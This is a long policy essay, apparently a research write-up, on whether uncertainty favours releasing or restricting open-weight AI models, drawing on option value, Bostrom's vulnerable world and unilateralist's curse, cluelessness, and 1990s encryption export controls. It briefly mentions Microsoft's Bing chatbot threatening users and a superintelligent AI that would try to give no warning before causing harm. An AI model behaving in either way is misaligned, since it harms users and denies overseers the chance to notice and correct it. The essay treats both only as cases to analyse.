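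But harms can be hidden too. A bank may never find out that the person who broke into its systems used an open-weight model, and the developer has no way to tell the bank. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that researchers neglect harms that are difficult to measure. For example, it is fairly easy to notice when a language model insults a demographic group, but harder to detect prejudice in the associations it makes between words. Hidden benefits are a reason to raise the estimate and hidden harms are a reason to lower it, and it isn't obvious which adjustment should be larger.

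Regulators' incentives are also mixed. In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the public hates to prepare for a threat but loves to react, or overreact, after something has gone wrong. If this is right, governments will restrict too little before the first disaster and too much after it. Hayek's bias would then apply only after that disaster.

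Hayek's remedy is to treat freedom as a principle that needs no justification in each case, instead of weighing cases individually. This still leaves room for some restrictions on releases. In the 1971 essay he exempts the enforcement of general rules from his criticism, and in *The Constitution of Liberty* he allows the state to use coercion to stop people from coercing each other. He considers liberty incompatible with needing permission for most of what one does, so he would presumably dislike an agency that approved or rejected each new model at its discretion. A narrow rule that applied to everyone, such as a ban on publishing any model that demonstrably helps amateurs make biological weapons, would be much easier to reconcile with his principles.

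### Side effects of restriction

In June 2026, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu warned in Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that restrictions adopted out of fear of China would backfire. American start-ups that can't afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices already rely on open models, many of them Chinese. They argued that a ban would hurt these companies and discourage open development at home, while the rest of the world, which also wants open models, would adopt China's. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner similarly predicted that licensing and limits on publication would make American models much harder to release without eliminating open AI.

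Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, worry more about the effect on government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known. A state's first attempts to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore be inadequate. It might then ban open weights, later require a license for each new model, and eventually control what researchers may publish. They challenge supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

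These objections are serious, and they don't depend on the surprises from a release being good. In the numerical example, withholding the model was worth 0. If a ban would do 25 units of damage, withholding would score −25, and a release that scores −10 would be the less bad option.

These arguments, however, depend on predicting the effects of a ban, so they are hard to combine with the claim that effects are too uncertain to predict. Anyone who says that nobody can know what will happen if Moonshot releases its next model should be equally unsure what will happen if Congress forbids American companies to release theirs. It is more consistent to accept that some effects are predictable, including those of bans, and to compare them. Earlier restrictions on software are the natural place to look for evidence.

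The side effects also depend on who restricts what. Lambert and Xu's warning is about one country banning a technology that other countries will still supply. It is much less relevant when a company withholds a model more advanced than anything its foreign rivals have, because users then have no equivalent to switch to, at least for a few months.

### Which way have surprises fallen in software?

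Supporters of open weights often cite the history of open source software. Lambert and Xu write that more than 90% of the world's software is built on open source, which has produced over $8 trillion in economic benefits, and that the first version of Facebook ran entirely on it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that the open source operating system Linux runs on over 96% of the top million servers and on all of the 500 fastest supercomputers. Microsoft's July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opens with the same history and adds that the American military relies on open source software.

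This shows that open source software is enormously useful, but it is less direct evidence about surprises. People expect an operating system to run servers, even if few expected Linux to run so many of them. The $8 trillion figure also counts benefits without subtracting the harm that criminals do with the same tools. And people are more likely to remember the projects that changed the world than the ones that went nowhere.

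Zittrain's evidence is more relevant, because many of his examples are things that the original designers didn't plan, and he compares the internet with more tightly controlled networks. In the 1980s, companies such as CompuServe ran private networks and decided what to offer on them, whereas on the internet users decided. The private networks had more content at first but stagnated, while people on the internet invented the web, online shopping and blogs. Rich, established companies repeatedly missed opportunities that amateurs took. IBM and Microsoft spent billions on OS/2, an operating system that failed, while two students wrote Mosaic, the first graphical web browser for PCs, in three months. In 1995 a programmer built the first wiki so that a few hundred colleagues could discuss their work, and six years later it inspired Wikipedia.

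Zittrain also acknowledges the bad surprises. When he wrote, 90% of email was spam, and one well-made virus could disable millions of machines. He thinks open systems typically attract inventive people, succeed beyond anyone's expectations, and then attract people who exploit them, until the public demands that somebody lock them down.

Software that finds security flaws is a closer parallel to the abilities that worry governments today. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained more from fuzzers than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems, but it could have gone the other way. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years were rougher. For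 a while, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

So the premise holds up well for ordinary software. Nobody has fully weighed the benefits against the harms, but it would be hard to argue that the world would be better off if governments had required the internet's early developers to foresee its uses. People could also recover from many of the harms by deleting the spam or repairing the machine.

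### Does this carry over to AI?

Lambert and Xu argue that AI changes none of this, and some evidence supports them. Brooks (2025) reports in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that by August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. These numbers suggest the kind of tinkering Zittrain described, though they count files rather than useful inventions, and many of the derivatives may be nearly identical. An article in Just Security suggests that open models speed up adaptation more than they advance the most capable systems, and that there are other ways to get the benefits of openness.

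People who warned about open AI have also been wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* describes a careful Dr Good, who works out how to build a superintelligence but waits until she can make it safe. If she publishes her findings, a careless Dr Amoral downloads them, puts them in his supercomputer and ends human control of the world. Alexander, who opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open, now says that he and other critics expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, and didn't know how much computation training would take. Today someone who downloads a model can use it, but can't easily turn it into a better one. This illustrates premise 1 well, since openness turned out safer than expected.

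But the reason that surprises in software tend to be good applies only partly to AI. Zittrain, like Hayek, relies on selection, in which many people adopt good applications and nobody bothers with bad ones. This works when the person who chooses an application also suffers if it is bad, but the victims of a computer virus never chose it. Criminals also imitate success, so effective attacks spread too. Whether surprises are good on balance therefore depends on how much they affect people who had no say, and on how well those people can defend themselves.

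Zittrain imagines a children's chemistry set that is very powerful and very easy to use. As the set allows more experiments, the potential for harm grows, until an accident or a malicious user could endanger the whole neighbourhood. He thinks people should have more freedom to experiment with information technology than with physics, because its misuse is less likely to hurt anyone physically. That reason applies to an AI model that only writes code and answers email, but a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen, though also just a file, is closer to the chemistry set.

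Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that an attacker who gets advice from AI still has to buy materials, get access to equipment and acquire practical skills that are difficult to learn from a text. Governments can intervene at each step, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These obstacles make a very bad surprise less likely, but they don't put AI back in the same category as a text editor, because their argument relies on precautions that, as they complain, governments have been slow to take.

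Nobody can recall or reliably update published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, also notes. Bad surprises may therefore continue long after release. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that later improvements can give an open model abilities that weren't apparent when its developer tested it. Some of these improvements will be useful to everyone, but the test results become less reliable as the improvements accumulate.

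The software record therefore seems a decent guide to most uses of most models. If the only foreseeable harms of a release are more spam and worse homework, we can reasonably expect unforeseen uses to more than make up for them. But the record tells us little about rare, very large harms to third parties, because ordinary software could rarely cause them. For those cases, nobody has good evidence that surprises average +30 rather than −30.

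### Who should bear the burden of proof?

If the evidence doesn't settle which way surprises fall, much depends on who has to prove what. Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less costly way, and they should have evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. We wouldn't accept limits on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm, he argues, so we shouldn't accept them for AI. Otherwise everyone will depend on a few companies for an essential technology, which he calls digital feudalism. (Brooks previously led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.)

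Others support a similar standard on different grounds. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023) treats publishing a model as expression, which a state may limit only on concrete evidence of a real danger and in proportion to it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that precaution is sometimes right but needs a stronger justification when it restricts people who haven't caused the harm, when it bypasses the normal democratic process, or when less restrictive alternatives exist.

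Brooks supported his case with the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found no scientific consensus on the risk that people would use AI to manipulate public opinion. The report also found it unclear how AI affected the overall balance between attackers and defenders, or terrorists' real-world ability to make pathogens. In August 2025, Brooks concluded that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. A year later Alexander, who is neutral about open weights and doesn't want a ban yet, described AI as very good and maybe superhuman at hacking. Brooks's standard may still be right, but some of the evidence he thought was missing has since appeared.

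Brooks's treatment of confidence is also questionable. He writes that risk depends on the probability of a harm, its consequences and confidence in those estimates. Suppose experts can't agree whether a release has a 0% or a 2% chance of killing 100,000 people, and both views seem equally plausible. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, the same as if everyone agreed on 1%. Low confidence is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't make the expected harm smaller. Brooks could answer that speculative estimates of risk tend to be exaggerated, which may well be true. But then speculative estimates of benefit should be lowered just as much, and he asks governments to weigh "proven risks" against benefits that he admits aren't guaranteed.

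Casper and colleagues make the most developed case against a high standard of evidence. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but think the available evidence is biased towards harms that have already happened and harms that companies are willing to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and the successes helped engineers disregard warnings. A regulator who insisted on evidence of actual harm would have had none before the explosion.

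They also think people often demand more evidence in order to delay action. They present side by side three anonymous quotations that are hard to tell apart: a doctor's testimony on tobacco from 1965, a paper against climate policy from 1990, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation in California. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't prove that the members of Congress were wrong, because people who correctly reject a false alarm also say that the evidence is too weak.

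Industry could still control the evidence, because the companies have the models, the usage records and most of the money. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to American regulators, refers to earlier work on "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex information. A high standard of proof in effect permits release if the government has to prove harm with evidence that the companies hold.

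Several writers put the burden on the developer instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation before the release of any model that might help create weapons of mass destruction, and opposes promising in advance to publish it. Özcan and colleagues want developers to meet concrete, testable safety criteria, and to defer a release when they can't make it safe. Taken literally, a demand for proof of safety would block every release, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose tool is harmless. Requiring tests for specific dangers avoids this problem, but a model that passes them could still be dangerous in ways nobody thought to test for.

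Alexander suggests waiting. He argues that small disasters will probably come before large ones, because AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted anthrax letters would kill one or two people, and the government would then ban open weights with public support. He acknowledges the main counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so quickly that there might be no attempts between those two stages. A ban after the first attack could stop only later models, so the plan depends on the models already in circulation being too weak for a much worse attack. He doesn't extend the argument to a superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning.

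The two sides disagree less about what to do first. Brooks would accept a rule requiring developers of the most capable models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal. The developer has the model and can test it most cheaply, so it makes sense to require the developer to produce the evidence, regardless of who has the burden of proof on a ban.

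Brooks would presumably still let a developer publish a model whose test results are alarming but inconclusive, while *Superintelligence Strategy* would not. They disagree partly about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts observed harms, but also modelling, simulations and adversarial tests, in which experts deliberately try to make a system do harm. That seems right. If a laboratory test shows that novices can complete most steps of a dangerous procedure with a model's help, the risk is no longer speculative, even if nobody has died.

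It also seems right to require more proof when a restriction is broad and less when the possible harm is extreme. A state that wants to ban all open-weight models above a certain size should need very good evidence, because the ban would block a great many harmless uses, including the unforeseen ones that Hayek and Zittrain valued. It should need less evidence to delay a single model that has done badly on a safety test for biological weapons.

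## Could the same uncertainty justify holding code back?

A developer can publish a delayed release later but can never take the files back after publishing them. Supporters of restriction can therefore accept what their opponents say about unpredictable consequences and still want to hold some models back.

Unpredictability alone doesn't justify holding code back. *Rethinking the AI Race*, an opinion essay in The Regulatory Review, points out that ordinary algorithms are predictable and AI models mostly aren't. It concludes that open source AI, which it compares to a Ferrari engine without brakes, isn't advisable. But nobody fully understands closed models either, so the same reasoning would count against selling access to them. A good argument for withholding weights has to rely on something specific to publication, most obviously that it's permanent.

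### The value of waiting

A government deciding whether to turn a forest into farmland may have a good idea what the crops will be worth but not know whether the forest contains anything precious, such as useful genetic material. It can't undo the mistake of clearing a precious forest, but if it waits and finds nothing special, it can still clear the land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this kind of problem, as did Claude Henry in the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the result that when a choice is irreversible and all-or-nothing, and more information may arrive, it can be best to delay even if waiting has drawbacks. Economists have argued about how far this extends to choices that come in degrees, but making a file public is all-or-nothing.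 The gain from waiting is called the option value, or "quasi-option value" in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis. The calculation uses ordinary averages and doesn't assume that anyone is unusually afraid of risk.

Suppose that releasing a model is worth +100 with probability 0.9 and −500 with probability 0.1. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, which is better than the 0 from withholding it forever. But suppose the developer can wait a year, losing 10 in delayed benefits, and will learn during that year which case holds. It will then release the model only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80.

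If the developer learns nothing during the year, it will publish anyway, because the gamble is still worth 40 on average. Waiting is then worth 30. Waiting is also worth 30 if someone else will release an equivalent model, since the world gets the same gamble whatever this developer does.

Most real cases are in between. Let *r* be the chance that a year of testing shows the model is dangerous if it is, and let *q* be the chance that someone else publishes an equivalent anyway. If the tests never raise a false alarm, waiting beats immediate release by 50 × *r* × (1 − *q*) − 10.

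| Chance that tests expose a dangerous model | Chance that an equivalent comes out anyway | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +40 |
| 100% | 50% | +15 |
| 50% | 50% | +2.5 |
| 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | any | −10 |
| any | 100% | −10 |

Delaying a release can be worthwhile even when the tests are quite poor, as long as nobody else is about to publish. Delay quickly becomes pointless when rivals are close behind, and a developer whose model is no better than those already on Hugging Face gains nothing by waiting.

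People who emphasise unpredictability can fairly reply that, as the OECD chapter notes, delay achieves nothing if it can't reduce our ignorance, and much of what we learn about a technology comes from letting people use it. If Hayek is right that good uses emerge from thousands of strangers trying things, a year in the developer's laboratory won't reveal them.

This argument is more convincing for benefits than for harms, because a developer can test for particular dangers, or sell access for a while and see how people try to misuse the model. But the developer has to do some of this work during the year. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after opening access to the model, which left little time to learn from its customers.

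The importance of option value can also be overstated. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty did justify more conservation, but option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right. The same may well be true of AI. Two people using the same formula will reach different conclusions if one puts the probability of the bad case at 0.001 and the other at 0.1.

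### Restriction can be irreversible too

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has written at length both for and against precaution, describes it in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) as giving something up to preserve the status quo while new information arrives. This is hard to apply to AI because the status quo may change even if code is held back.

In a trivial sense, nothing is reversible. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs in one direction, so any loss is permanent. If a model would have helped a hospital find a flaw in its software this year, releasing it next year won't undo a break-in that exploited the flaw. The cost of 10 in the example is meant to include such losses.

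More seriously, a temporary restriction could change who has power. While a ban on open weights lasts, only a few companies sell the best models. They gain the money and political influence to keep the ban in place, and their customers' businesses come to depend on them. By the time evidence shows that release would be safe, the people with the authority to permit it may not want to.

Suppose waiting could entrench a few companies or officials so firmly that the result is as bad as the disaster, a loss of 500. With perfect learning, waiting was worth 80 and releasing was worth 40. A chance of entrenchment of about 7% would remove waiting's advantage. This is lower than the 10% chance of disaster that made waiting attractive.

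Climate policy involves the same kind of choice. According to the OECD chapter, money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that happens while governments wait for better science is also irreversible. Acting and waiting each close off some options, so we have to compare the two.

For AI, the comparison depends a lot on who is waiting and for how long. One developer keeping its model private for a year hardly entrenches anyone, especially if competitors can still publish. A permanent licensing agency is much more likely to do so. Option value is therefore a better argument for a delay with an end date than for a ban, and a ban that expires unless the legislature renews it would be easier to defend than one that continues by default.

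### Losses nobody can make up

A society could make up for a loss of 500 with a few good releases, but some losses might be too large to recover from. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far through luck rather than care, and that we have no way to uninvent a technology.

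Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any bright student could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have removed all the glass and batteries from the world.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

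- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- States have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

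Publishing a model's weights gives its abilities to everyone, including the few people in the last category. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. He guesses that persuading half of them to change their minds might reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5% or 10%, because one attacker may be enough if the weapon is sufficiently destructive. Restricting access can do more while a dangerous technology still requires special equipment. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for customers, so that nobody could simply buy the machine. Closed AI models work on the same principle.

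An unrecoverable loss can account for most of the expected harm even when it's unlikely. Suppose society gains 100 units of value a year from new technology and can expect to keep doing so for another 1,000 years. An accident that destroys 500 units sets it back five years. A catastrophe that ends the process loses up to 100,000, so a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of up to 1,000, or ten years of gains. Hayek's and Zittrain's confidence in experimentation doesn't extend to this case, because trial and error only works if people survive their errors.

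But Bostrom's analysis suggests that withholding information is at best a stopgap. In his story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that a nuclear bomb is easy to make and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. If he doesn't tell them why, they'll ignore him, and if he does, he spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, physicists will wonder why, and some of them will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery anyway.

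The delay may still be useful. Bostrom wants societies to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. A year without open weights helps more if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model can find, and much less against a weapon for which no good defence exists.

Bostrom's general solution for weapons of that kind is far more drastic than keeping weights private. He describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to send the police. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. He also thinks strong global governance would be necessary. He barely discusses the objections, though he stresses that he doesn't consider them weak. One is that a government with such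 powers might be impossible to remove if it became tyrannical, which would be another loss nobody could recover from.

The hypothesis therefore gives supporters of restriction a decent reason to delay the most dangerous releases, but not to expect the delay to solve the problem.

### How small a chance is worth worrying about?

Arguments from catastrophe are easy to abuse. In the option-value example, waiting a year meant a loss of 10. If waiting reveals whether the release would cause a disaster with a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster is higher than 10 ÷ *L*. That threshold is 2% for a loss of 500, one in 5,000 for a loss of 50,000, and one in 500 million for a loss of 5 billion. Anyone who wants to stop a release can keep imagining worse disasters until the threshold is low enough. By this reasoning, nobody should have published text editors, since one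 of them might have helped somebody write the instructions for a doomsday weapon.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticizes a strong version of the principle that puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He says it "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including regulation and doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids all of them.

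Under the strong principle, a developer may neither publish an AI model nor withhold it, because we can't rule out a disaster either way. Publishing the model might help a terrorist, while withholding it might deprive a hospital of the tool that would have stopped a deadly cyberattack, or help a few companies acquire too much power. People can use the principle to choose between the two only by ignoring the risks on one side.

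A weaker version avoids the problem. Under it, a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing about a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein distinguishes this from the strong version, which isn't limited to such threats and also reverses the burden of proof. The weak version lets a government act before the science is settled, but it doesn't specify which action to take, so someone still has to compare the risks.

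The Center for Progressive Reform argues that critics of precaution exaggerate how evenly balanced the risks are. In its example, conserving energy could replace many offshore oil wells with no appreciable risk, while drilling could cause catastrophic and irreversible damage. This is a good answer when a safe alternative exists, as it may in some AI cases. If a model does badly on a safety test for biological weapons, withholding it might prevent the discovery of a cure, but the developer can still search for the cure itself or let medical researchers use the model without giving them the weights. Both harms are possible, but only the weapons risk is supported by test results, and the risk of missing a cure is easy to reduce.

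Other cases are harder to decide. If the alternative to publication is that three companies control a technology everyone needs, the danger of concentrated power is realistic. A sensible rule would ignore disasters on either side for which nobody can describe a plausible path or offer any evidence, and then compare the rest. That would exclude the doomsday text editor but still let a government act on a 2% risk it has good reason to believe in.

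### When many developers decide separately

The examples so far involved one developer making one estimate. In practice, several developers may be able to publish models with similar abilities, and a dangerous ability becomes public as soon as one of them publishes its model.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many releases. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of publication is about 65% with ten developers and 88% with twenty. The risk remains even if all of them are careful, public-spirited and not biased in favour of release,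 because the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

The real figure could be lower, because the formula assumes independent errors, and developers who use the same safety tests may all make the same mistake. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance of a bad release would be 10% however many developers there were. The figure could also be higher, because companies also publish to win customers and embarrass competitors, and the model omits these motives.

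The probability *p* also depends on how harmful the release would be. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each agent's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of judging the release beneficial, and with four agents the chance of a mistaken release is about 50%. If the true value is −3, each agent's chance of misjudging it falls to 0.13%, and even with ten agents the chance of a mistaken release is only about 1.3%. The unilateralist's curse therefore leads mostly to releases that are somewhat harmful. It leads to disastrous ones when estimates are very unreliable, as they may be for new kinds of models.

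Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done it but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", and rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. The American magazine *The Progressive* is a less clear case. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew the design of the hydrogen bomb, its staff worked the design out and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether they were wrong.

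Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, let the group decide, or act only on a clearly positive estimate. In the paper's model, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. If our ten developers voted, the chance that a majority would be wrong is about 0.015%, compared with the 65% chance that at least one is. Scientists have cooperated in this way before. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines.

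The model would be harder to apply to AI. It assumes that agents hold back because they believe the initiative is harmful, so a developer who wants to publish should take the others' restraint as evidence. But OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to keep their weights private, so Moonshot can't infer much from their restraint about whether publication is dangerous. National laws don't remove the curse either, because the country with the most optimistic regulators can allow what the others forbid.

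The curse also weakens the case for one developer waiting on its own. Suppose one of the ten developers is deciding whether to wait, and its model is in fact dangerous. There is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish an equivalent model by mistake. Even with perfect tests, this reduces the advantage of waiting in the earlier example from 40 to about 9, so waiting is worth much more if the developers agree to do it together.

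The opposite curse arises when many people have vetoes. If ten authorities must all approve a beneficial release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly considering it dangerous, there is again a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A system that required approval from a safety institute, a defence ministry and an export-control office would have some of this problem. Adding more checks makes both dangerous and useful releases less likely.

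People who favour open release may answer that acting alone has generally turned out well in the past, as a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American record of the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably thought that leaking the papers was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone benefited them.

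All this is plausible, but it makes the curse only one pressure among several. The curse justifies extra restraint only where other pressures don't already produce too much restraint. In 2026, several companies are competing to publish the best open model, so excessive restraint among them doesn't seem to be the main problem.

### Does uncertainty about the distant future cancel out?

All these calculations require rough estimates of the consequences, and moral philosophers have long debated whether we can make them. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about most of the effects of what we do. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, adapts one of his examples, in which a doctor saves a pregnant woman's life and many centuries later one of her descendants is Hitler. Even a short car journey delays other people slightly and so changes which children they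 conceive, and those children go on to affect everyone after them. If the unknown effects are much bigger than the known ones, the known ones seem a poor basis for any decision.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), replies that many of these cases, which she calls simple cluelessness, are harmless. Helping an old lady across the road might eventually lead to a dictator, but leaving her where she is might do so in equally plausible ways. These unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expected value, even though the actual effects almost certainly don't, since the sum of many random steps tends to drift further from zero. We can therefore ignore them and look at what we can foresee.

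If publishing a model were like this, neither side could appeal to its unforeseen effects.

But Greaves also describes complex cluelessness, in which we have some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Saving children from malaria probably affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Her other examples include large government decisions, such as going to war or raising taxes.

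A decision to publish or ban powerful models looks complex in this sense. Open weights may leave power more widely spread for generations, or they may speed up an arms race that no one can stop. These stories aren't twins that cancel out. They rely on different evidence, and being unsure which is right doesn't make them equally likely. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes Greaves's distinction and considers the problem worse than she does.)

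This kind of uncertainty undermines both the claim that openness will surely prove best in the long run and the claim that restriction is the cautious choice, so it doesn't make either policy the default.

The known dangers and benefits of a model still matter despite this uncertainty. Chappell argues that unknown considerations can't count against known ones until somebody shows which choice they support. Saving a child still has the value of a life saved, even if we can't foresee all its effects. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, adds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the effects of each act. If a government has good evidence that a model helps people make pathogens, it shouldn't ignore that evidence because the distant future is hard to predict.

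Greaves explores the idea that in complex cases we should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the evidence about the earlier model, worth +100 or −500, supports any probability of disaster between 5% and 30%, releasing it now is worth between +70 and −80. Withholding it forever is worth 0, so neither choice is better across the whole range. The most liberal rule Greaves considers counts an act as wrong only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both choices.

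Waiting a year to learn the truth is worth between 60 and 85. That is better than releasing now or withholding forever at every probability in the range, so people who disagree about the odds should still agree to wait. Under the liberal rule, the other two choices are no longer permissible.

Waiting a year only helps with questions that can be answered in that time. Testing can show whether a model helps novices make pathogens, but not whether open weights will leave power more evenly spread in 2100. Someone whose position depends mainly on the distant future would learn very little by waiting.

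## What happened when software was restricted before?

Supporters and opponents of restriction both make predictions, and a few earlier cases are old enough to check them against. Each case can be used to test only some predictions, because nobody could observe what would have happened without export controls on encryption in the 1990s, or if OpenAI had released GPT-2 immediately in 2019.

### Encryption as a munition

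Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were armies, diplomats and banks, and the US government put it on the Munitions List along with tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but exporters needed a licence. The main reason was that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, expected to lose access to those communications if strong American encryption products spread abroad. The FBI later added that it would lose its wiretaps on criminals and terrorists.

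In practice, the US government let companies export weak encryption. From 1992, they could usually export ordinary commercial software if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ 128-bit keys but only about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, which is few enough for computers to try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours with about 250 university workstations.

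In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program with strong encryption called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"). He hurried to finish it because a Senate bill urged communications companies to make sure the government could get readable copies of messages. People posted PGP on the internet, and it soon reached other countries. The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

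By then programmers had noticed that the controls didn't cover books. In 1994 the State Department ruled that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could leave the country, but that a floppy disk containing source code from the same book could not. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, Zimmermann's company printed a new version in twelve volumes of more than 6,000 pages altogether. About 70 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and corrected the errors, which took them over 1,000 hours, and then published a version that anyone outside the United States could legally use. (This wouldn't work for a large AI model. Printing the weights of Kimi K3 would take hundreds of millions of pages.)

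Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, but officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, so the government couldn't require permission to publish it. A district court agreed, and in 1999 an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

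Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged US export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He lost at first because the district judge considered source code mainly a working device. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may still regulate what code does if its interest is strong enough. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test. The courts therefore left open how far the government may restrict dangerous code. Whether a model's weights count as speech is a further question.

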